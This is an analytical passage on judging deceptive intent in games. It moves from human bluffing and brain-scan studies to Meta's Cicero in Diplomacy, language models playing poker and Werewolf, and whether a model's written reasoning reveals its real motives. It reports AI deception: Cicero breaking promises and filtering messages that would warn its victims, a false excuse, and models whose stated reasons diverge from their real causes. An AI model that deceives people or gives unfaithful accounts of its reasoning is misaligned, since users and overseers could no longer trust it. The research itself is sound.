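An experiment in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* (Terada and Yamada, 2017) suggests the opposite of what the proposed line between Ada and Ben implies. The line implies that people who think about their opponent will exploit them, while people who ignore their opponent will follow an equilibrium strategy.

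Researchers first showed 25 students videos of a laptop, a bear-like robot, a humanoid robot called NAO and a man, and asked them to rate each one on 20 items. The students rated the man highest on a group of items that included having a mind, having emotions and not acting by predefined rules.

Another 85 students then played penny-matching, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each side half the time. Each student saw one of the four opponents on the screen, but the same simple program made every opponent's choices.

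The students played 15 games of six rounds, with the last round of each game worth 20 times as much as the others. In the first three games, the program followed an obvious pattern for all six rounds, such as heads every time. From the fourth game on, it always followed a pattern for five rounds and broke it in the sixth, for example by playing heads five times and then tails. Anyone who expected the break could therefore win the last round of every remaining game.

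For the first three games, the students exploited the pattern equally well against all four opponents. Nearly everyone lost the bonus round of the fourth game. After that, the groups facing machines won significantly more bonus rounds than the group facing the man did. Terada and Yamada infer that students facing a machine took its trick for a new fixed rule and exploited it, while those who thought a man had played the trick expected him to change again and mixed their choices to protect themselves.

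In the one-bet game, Ben likewise has a reason to bluff about as often as Ada if he thinks Carl is watching him and will soon start to call. Ben then plays close to equilibrium because he thinks Carl can work out what he is doing. This is different from attributing a false belief to Carl, so Ben's caution isn't evidence of deceptive intent. It does show that a player can think hard about an opponent and still play close to equilibrium.

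The experiment supports this reversal less firmly than Terada and Yamada suggest. They didn't ask the 85 players whether they thought their opponent had a mind, relying instead on the ratings from the first group. They also inferred mixed play from a lower rate of winning the bonus round, but players could equally have won less often because they were confused, or because they expected a second trick and guessed wrong. All four groups won more than half of the later bonus rounds, while a player who chose at random would have won half. So the students facing the man exploited him less, but probably didn't stop altogether.

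The results from the first three games show that a human face did not make anyone cautious until the opponent had broken a pattern. People seem to have needed both the face and this trick before they changed how they played.

### How much a brain scan shows

Inferring a mental process from an active brain region, known as reverse inference, is risky when the region does several things. Carter and Huettel acknowledge this problem with the TPJ, which is also active during tasks involving attention, memory and language. People with damage near the right TPJ often fail to notice objects on their left. Carter and Huettel write that reverse inference from a single study may be of little use except as a guide to further research.

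They think the inference is stronger when it draws on many studies. Using a database of about 4,000, they argue that activity in one part of the TPJ, the lower angular gyrus, probably means the brain is engaged in some form of social processing. Even if they are right, such activity would not show that Ben believes Carl is wrong about his cards.

Ogawa and Kameda (2019), in *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction*, tried to separate two kinds of social processing. They scanned 30 students who played a version of penny-matching against three opponents: another student, a program that learned from the player's choices, and a program with a fixed equilibrium strategy. The students knew which opponent they were playing.

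The fixed program was an opponent like Ada. It chose one option a quarter of the time, and a match on that option paid the student 60 yen. It chose the other option three quarters of the time, and a match on that one paid 20 yen. Either option therefore earned the student 15 yen on average, so the student had nothing to gain from predicting the program. The students' choices against the learning program resembled their choices against the human and differed from those against the fixed program.

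Activity in the right TPJ did not follow this division. It was higher against the human than against either program, and it was unrelated to the students' choices. Activity in the left TPJ followed the division better. It was correlated with choices against the human and the learning program, but not significantly with choices against the fixed one. Ogawa and Kameda suggest that the right TPJ registers that the opponent is a person, while the left is involved in working out what an opponent infers about oneself. The evidence for the left TPJ is moderate, since the correlations were 0.48 against the human, 0.43 against the learning program and 0.34 against the fixed program.

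This weakens the case that Carter and colleagues' players modeled the person's beliefs. TPJ activity may have predicted their bluffs only against the person because the TPJ responds partly to a person's presence. But this doesn't explain Volz and colleagues' result, because their senders faced a human receiver in every game and still showed more right TPJ activity when they were deceptive.

That comparison has a different weakness. The senders decided for themselves when to deceive, and the averages imply that about 70% of the false messages came from games where interests conflicted, compared with about a quarter of the plain truths. Some of the difference in brain activity may therefore come from weighing conflicting payoffs. Volz and colleagues checked whether activity during lies rose with the size of the conflict. It rose in several frontal regions but not in the TPJ, which makes this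 explanation less likely there.

Other findings suggest that the region may be involved in moral thinking. Zheltyakova and colleagues cite a study in which the right TPJ was more active during lies than during truth-telling only when people considered the lie harmful. In another, electrical stimulation of the region made people worse at deceiving, possibly because it strengthened their moral self-control. A judge who took right TPJ activity as a sign of deceptive intent might sometimes be detecting guilt instead.

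The samples are also small. The results on bluffing come from 18 people, and Terada and Yamada had about 21 students for each opponent. All of these studies report averages over many trials or people, while a judge usually has to assess one bet by one player.

The sender's expectation is a better kind of evidence than the scan because the sender reports it directly, but asking for it can affect the answer. A sender who has to predict the receiver's choice after every message will soon start to think about it before sending the next one, while people who play without these questions may think about it much less. The question also comes after the message, so some answers may be guesses the sender made only when asked. Researchers could test whether the questions change the messages by asking only half of the senders and comparing the two groups.

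### Evidence from what a player gives up

Behavior can sometimes show more about intent than a brain scan does. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, analyzed a bargaining game with 76 people. In each of 60 rounds, a buyer learned what an object was worth, from 1 to 10, and suggested a price to a seller, who didn't know the value. The seller then set the price. If the price was below the value, they traded and the buyer kept the difference. Neither player found out whether a trade had gone through.

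Some buyers suggested higher prices for more valuable objects, which gave the seller useful information. Others always suggested low prices, so the seller learned nothing from them. A third group, the strategists, suggested high prices for cheap objects and low prices for valuable ones. Because strategists and honest buyers both sent a mixture of high and low suggestions, the seller could not tell them apart.

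A strategist who suggests 8 for an object worth 3 will probably lose that trade. The loss is small, and the high suggestion makes a later suggestion of 2 for an object worth 9 more believable. The strategist gives up something now to create an impression, as the Row player does by accepting 5 instead of 5.5 in the first round. Since buyers got no feedback, they could not have learned by trial and error that this seller responded well to the tactic. They could still have brought a general rule from earlier experience, but this is about as close as these experiments come to showing that people intend to influence what someone else believes.

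The brain regions that distinguished the strategists were in the frontal lobe and the retrosplenial cortex, deep in the back of the brain. Luo and colleagues could identify strategic deception with 80% accuracy from how strongly activity in some regions predicted activity in others. However, they had first used the buyers' suggestions to decide who was a strategist, so anyone with 60 rounds of suggestions and values can make that judgment without the scan.

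### Why the experiments leave the definition open

These studies provide good evidence that people can mislead with true statements, that they do so more when they benefit from it, and that they play differently depending on what kind of opponent they think they have. The studies can't establish what deception is, because researchers have to decide which choices count as deceptive before they can compare them with anything else.

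Volz and colleagues hold that a deceiver has to anticipate the receiver's mental state, so they expected activity in brain regions linked to theory of mind. Terada and Yamada instead describe deception as a use of behavior-reading. If somebody tends to respond to a signal in a certain way, a deceiver can profit by giving the signal when it is false. By that description, counting Carl's folds is a typical way for Ben to prepare a deception.

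Even a perfect scanner would not resolve this disagreement. Suppose it showed beyond doubt that the players in Carter and colleagues' experiment thought about beliefs when they bluffed the person, and only about the odds when they bluffed the computer. Volz and colleagues could say that only the bluffs against the person were intended to deceive. Terada and Yamada could accept the scan and still count a bluff against the computer as deception if the player was exploiting a fixed response.

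## Judging mixed cases: Cicero and language models that play games

Researchers who scan players' brains have to guess at the plan behind a bluff. With some programs, a judge can read the plan itself, or the reasons the program wrote in English before it acted. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to negotiate with people in a board game, leaves such evidence, and so do the language models that now play poker and games with secret roles. Neither kind of program resembles Ada or Ben.

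### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero played Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, with no binding promises, and then all move at once. Meta entered the program in an online league without telling opponents which games included it. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* that Cicero averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%.

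The Brown on this team is Noam Brown, who had helped to build Libratus and Pluribus. Self-play alone would not work here, because a program that trains only against itself learns conventions that people don't share. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown compared it to a car that learns to drive on the left among its own copies and then crashes in an American city. Cicero therefore started from a model of human play and went through these steps:

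1. A neural network trained on human games estimated how likely each player was to make each move, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. A search adjusted these estimates toward moves that would benefit the player making them.
3. Cicero chose the move that did best against the adjusted estimates, with a small bonus for moves that people would make after the same conversation.
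4. For each message, it paired its own planned move with a move for the recipient. Among the moves that the recipient might plausibly make, it picked the one that was best for Cicero.
5. A language model wrote candidate messages to fit this pair of moves.
6. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would make Cicero do worse.

Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message, and played its latest plan at the end of the turn.

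The search in step 2 assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. In each round of the search, a move gets a probability in proportion to:

(probability that a human would make the move) × exp(value of the move / λ)

The number λ sets how much weight the formula gives to human habit. Suppose that people in a given position keep a promise 90% of the time, and that breaking it would be worth 0.05 more than keeping it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula puts the chance of a broken promise at 15% when λ is 0.1 and at 94% when λ is 0.01.

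Cicero chose its own moves by maximizing a move's value plus λ times the logarithm of the probability that a human would make it, with λ at only 0.003. In the same example, the human habit of keeping the promise would give that move an advantage of 0.003 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 0.007, so Cicero would break the promise for any larger gain. Bakhtin and colleagues intended conversations to shape Cicero's expectations of other players more than to restrict its own moves.

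### The designers' case for honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes one of them, Mike Lewis, making the stronger claim that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", because its messages matched the moves it planned at the time. The *Notes* also raise the question of whether Cicero could withhold information. On Reddit, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might abandon a move it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie".

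The reason for this policy was practical. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked with the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie. Brown likewise recalled on the podcast that the team tried to filter out messages that were "basically lies".

Cicero's training partly supports these statements. The team used a second model, trained on exchanges that appeared truthful, to label each human message with the moves it would imply if the sender meant it. A false promise of support therefore got the label "support". During a game, the language model received Cicero's real plan in place of the label and wrote what a sincere player with that plan might write. Experts checked messages from 126 situations and found 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, even before filtering.

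But the match between Cicero's messages and its plans was incomplete. The search chose only the moves for the current turn, and a model that imitated human play supplied the moves for later turns, so a promise about a later turn was not tied to anything the search had chosen. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them. An honest message could also warn the victim of a planned attack, so another filter estimated how every player would respond to a message and removed it if the response would hurt Cicero.

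### The charge of deception

*AI Deception* rejects the designers' account and accuses Cicero of "premeditated deception". Its main example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. *AI Deception* argues that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, since the plan with Germany came before the promise.

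In another exchange, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. The survey also includes a message unrelated to moves. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where Cicero had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) later measured how common broken promises were. They ran 24 games in which people knew that some of the other players were Cicero. Software compared players' promised moves with their actual moves, and people marked the messages they thought were lies.

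| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Taken for lies by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 0.76% | 14.4% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | Not applicable |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although the software flagged Cicero half as often as it flagged them. The software is a rough guide. Only about half of the commitments it flagged were really broken, and it missed false offers of alliance that mentioned no particular move. People also marked their own lies, which made up about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to other people. The software's results show no such difference, so it can't be measuring quite the same thing.

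Jonathan May, one of the researchers, concluded in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". This is evidence against the claim in *AI Deception* that Cicero is an expert liar, but it doesn't settle whether Cicero deceived England in game 438141.

### Which question divides the two sides

Cicero combined several methods. It estimated values through self-play, learned human habits from the games of thousands of strangers, and took England's messages into account when predicting England's moves. The two sides can agree on this. They can also agree that some players ended up with false beliefs, because the designers concede that Cicero didn't always do what it had discussed.

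They disagree about the third question, whether Cicero aimed at those beliefs. The designers defend Cicero on the basis of intention, arguing that it meant what it wrote and later changed its plan. *We need to talk about Cicero* calls this the "strategic flexibility" framing, contrasts it with the charge in *AI Deception*, and says that the survey largely dismisses it. The definition in *AI Deception* is based on the false beliefs that a system's signals produce, regardless of intention. Starace and colleagues likewise classify Cicero as deceptive because of what it caused its targets to accept, while acknowledging that its designers had aimed for honesty.

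By those definitions Cicero may well have deceived England, but "premeditated" is a claim about intention and needs separate evidence. The order of the messages is some evidence, since it rules out the simplest change-of-mind explanation. But it doesn't show what Cicero was planning when it made the promise, because Cicero revised its plan after every message and based its plans for later turns on imitation. A judge would need the plan Cicero had stored at that moment. If it already included the attack, the promise contradicted the plan, and the judge would then have to determine whether the program had selected the promise for its effect or the filter had failed to catch it.

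Cicero's message about being on the phone with its girlfriend is false whatever Cicero was planning. *AI Deception* suggests that the message may have won the other player's trust. Imitation better explains why Cicero sent it, since its plans contained only moves and its language model had learned from people who do make phone calls.

The filter against revealing messages is better evidence of an aim, so the case for deliberate concealment is stronger than the case for deliberate lying. If England were going to make the same moves whatever Cicero wrote, a warning would not harm Cicero's position and there would be no reason to filter it out. By the counterfactual test, the filter's purpose was therefore to influence England's moves. It did this by keeping England ignorant, which Chisholm and Feehan count as deception and Carson counts as withholding information.

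On the fourth question, the designers claim more than their system shows. The paper's summary describes Cicero as inferring players' "beliefs and intentions", but the designers acknowledge in the discussion section that the program reasoned about dialogue only in terms of moves in the current turn. Cicero did track who had seen which messages. When it planned an attack with Germany, it predicted England's moves without assuming that England knew about the plan. Its prediction also accounted for any false promise England had received. Cicero is therefore like Ben's more detailed notebook, which tracks the effects of Carl's belief without recording the belief.

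### Language models at the poker table

Language models can put an opponent's beliefs into words, which Cicero's planner could not do. Several public contests now test them at poker. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, partly to see how they adapted to one another. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest among nine models, most of which struggled with bluffing. A judge needs to know how often a model bluffed, against whom and why, and a table of winners is of limited use for that. *Poker Arena* similarly criticizes benchmarks that reduce play to a single score. It rated seven models on nine skills over 50 sessions of 1,000 hands, and tested how they played with and without memory.

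*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) counts plain bluffs separately from bluffs that a player made because its model of the opponent predicted a fold. Three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of no-limit hold'em in each of 20 sessions. The copies could keep written notes between hands in half of the sessions, and they received advice on poker strategy in half.

| Notes | Strategy advice | Hands with a plain bluff | Hands with a bluff tied to an opponent model |
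|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 19.8% | 0% |

The researchers graded opponent models by reading the players' notes, and the players without memory had instructions not to write any. This may explain some of the difference in the last column, which seems to show that a language model needs memory to bluff like Ben.

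Their grading scale has six levels, from no mention of an opponent to a description of what the opponent thinks of the player. The lower levels include notes that Ben might keep about Carl, such as a frequency ("folds 30%") or a type ("aggressive player"). The next two cover predictions about what an opponent will do and plans based on those predictions. Only the top level, with notes such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through", clearly concerns an opponent's belief. Lin and Hou write that individual players often reached this level, but their table gives an average maximum of 3 out of 5 for players with notes and advice. So it is unclear how many of the bluffs in the last column relied on a belief.

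The notes were not very accurate either. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is close to chance. Since all three players were copies of one model, there may have been few differences to describe. An inaccurate note can still explain a bluff, because Ben's intention depends on what he believes about Carl, even if that belief is wrong.

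Lin and Hou also found that players with notes followed a standard chart of opening hands less often (67% of the time, compared with 79%), and they interpret this as a departure from optimal play to exploit opponents. But the chart is much too cautious for a three-player game, as they acknowledge, so departing from it doesn't show that a player has left equilibrium.

### Games with secret roles

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and eliminate a villager each night. By day, everyone argues about whom to vote out. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) presents the game as a test of social deduction, alongside a tournament in two-player hold'em. *AI Deception* mentions an earlier experiment with a similar game, in which GPT-4 "killed" other players and persuaded the survivors that it was innocent.

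Unlike a poker player who bets a weak hand, a werewolf who claims to be a villager is lying by Sobel's test. The werewolf's aim is also easier to identify. A bluff can win the pot from someone who merely hates risk, but a claim of innocence helps a werewolf mainly by affecting what other players believe. If those players were sure to trust the werewolf anyway, the claim would be unnecessary.

Werewolves and real villagers both say they are villagers, so the claim alone may give the other players no information. A false story that fits what a particular player has seen is better evidence of intent to deceive. Even then, a language model playing a werewolf has instructions to win in that role, and its training data probably includes many accounts of people doing so. It may produce a typical werewolf's speech without working out what any of the other players believe.

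### Why written reasons are not proof

Suppose a language model writes, "Carl thinks I never bluff, so he will fold", and then bets a losing hand. That sentence is better evidence of deceptive intent than Ben's fold counts, because it gives Carl's false belief as the reason for the bet. But the model might only be imitating how poker players talk, or it might have made the same bet whatever it wrote.

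A training experiment shows how the imitation can arise. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) took expert moves from an equilibrium solver and had a language model write a professional-sounding explanation for each, covering matters such as the opponent's likely cards. They then trained another model on about 5,000 of these examples. Its reasoning sounded more expert, but it still could not play accurately.

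The solver had not used those explanations to choose its moves. Dai and colleagues' final system, ToolPoker, consults solvers during play and explains the moves they recommend. Someone who read only the explanations might mistake a player like Ada for one like Ben.

Dai and colleagues also found that a model's reasoning sometimes didn't match its move. The small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that a three and a ten made a weak hand that it should fold, and then raised. When the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rate the match between reasoning and action from 0 to 2, the models' average scores ranged from 1.53 to 1.88. Reasoning and action usually agreed, but not reliably enough for a judge to depend on the reasoning in a single hand. The newest model they rated was OpenAI's o4-mini, and current models may be more consistent.

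Even consistency would not be enough. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model until the parts of its written answer agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, but its predictions of the opponent were still worse than making the same guess every time. A model can also give a coherent explanation that leaves out the real cause. *AI Deception* describes a model that explained at length why it suspected a certain person of a crime, although tests showed that it had chosen suspects by race.

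### Changing the words to see whether the bluff changes

A judge who can rerun the model can test whether its reasons matter by changing Carl's habits, as in the earlier test. The judge only has to tell the model that Carl has called 80 of the last 100 bets instead of 30.

The judge could also leave Carl's record alone and edit the model's reasoning. If the model wrote that Carl folds too often, the judge changes "folds" to "calls" and lets the model continue from there. If it bluffs as much as before, that sentence probably wasn't causing the bluffs. Deleting the reasoning altogether is a cruder test. Language models can respond to small changes in wording, so the judge also needs to make an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing Carl's name, and compare the results.

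Xie and colleagues ran tests of this kind in their hide-and-seek game, where each round pays 1 or −1. They gave GPT-5.4 either the opponent's true beliefs or beliefs shuffled from other decisions. Its choices were better by an average of 0.30 per round with the true beliefs, so it was using their content and not just responding to the presence of a belief. Another model, which they had trained by reinforcement learning, changed its action in only 10.3% of decisions when they replaced true beliefs with shuffled ones. It may still have used the beliefs in the other decisions, because different beliefs often support the same action in a game with two choices.

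The poker evidence is less direct. Lin and Hou compared play before and after a player first wrote down a description of an opponent, in 43 pairs of players. The change was about twice as large as at an arbitrary point in sessions without notes (0.51 compared with 0.27 on their combined measure), but a separate significance test found no clear effect. The timing also doesn't show whether the note caused the change or whether something the player had just seen led to both. Removing notes had no consistent effect on plain bluffs. Without notes, they were less common among players with strategy advice and more common among players without it.

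Even a bluff that disappears when the judge edits Carl's record may depend only on a model of his behavior. To test for a model of his beliefs, the judge can adapt the earlier test in which Carl leaves the room. The judge keeps Carl's record the same and changes only whether he saw the language model show two bluffs.

### One hand, judged in full

One player in Lin and Hou's experiment wrote the note "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn". (The turn is the fourth shared card, which opens the third of four betting rounds.) Later, holding a nine and a six, it raised in three consecutive rounds and won when its opponent, presumably Doyle, folded. Lin and Hou count this as a bluff tied to an opponent model.

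*What produced the play?* The note came before the hand and recommended the kind of pressure that the player then applied, so the play looks like a response to Doyle. But players without notes made plain bluffs in 14% to 20% of hands, and this player might have raised anyway. If these were the first three rounds, Doyle folded where the note predicted, but if they were the last three, Doyle had already stayed in on the turn, and the note doesn't explain the final raise. A judge could test the note's effect by replaying the hand with the note reversed. Without that test, the best answer is that the play was probably exploitative, from a model with some general tendency to bluff.

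*Did it mislead Doyle?* Strong hands usually raise more often than weak ones, so three raises probably made Doyle think a strong hand was more likely than checks would have, which is enough for the play to count as misleading. Doyle may not have formed an outright false belief, since a player with nothing can fold without any firm view of the other hand. Doyle was also a language model, so its written reasoning might help show what it believed, with the same reservations as before.

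*Did the player aim at that effect?* If the note guided the raises, the player was aiming for a fold. That aim can be enough under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, but the traditional definition requires the player to aim at causing a belief. The note doesn't mention a belief, and a raise would work equally well against an opponent who folded because they hated risk.

*What did it represent about Doyle?* The note predicts what Doyle will do in a certain situation. That is more specific than a fold count, but it is still about behavior. The note would have represented a belief if the player had written that Doyle thought the player raised only with strong hands, and had given that as its reason to raise.

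Two careful judges could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the player intended to deceive Doyle. One might argue that "folds to aggression" is ordinary poker shorthand for "takes aggression as a sign of strength", and that a model trained on human writing uses it that way. If Doyle did believe the raises, this judge would find intentional deception. The other might reply that the phrase fits a frightened opponent just as well as a deceived one, and find only that the player exploited Doyle and probably misled it. Replaying the hand with changes to what Doyle had seen could show whether the model can use a belief about what Doyle thinks, but it would not show for certain that the model used one in the original hand.
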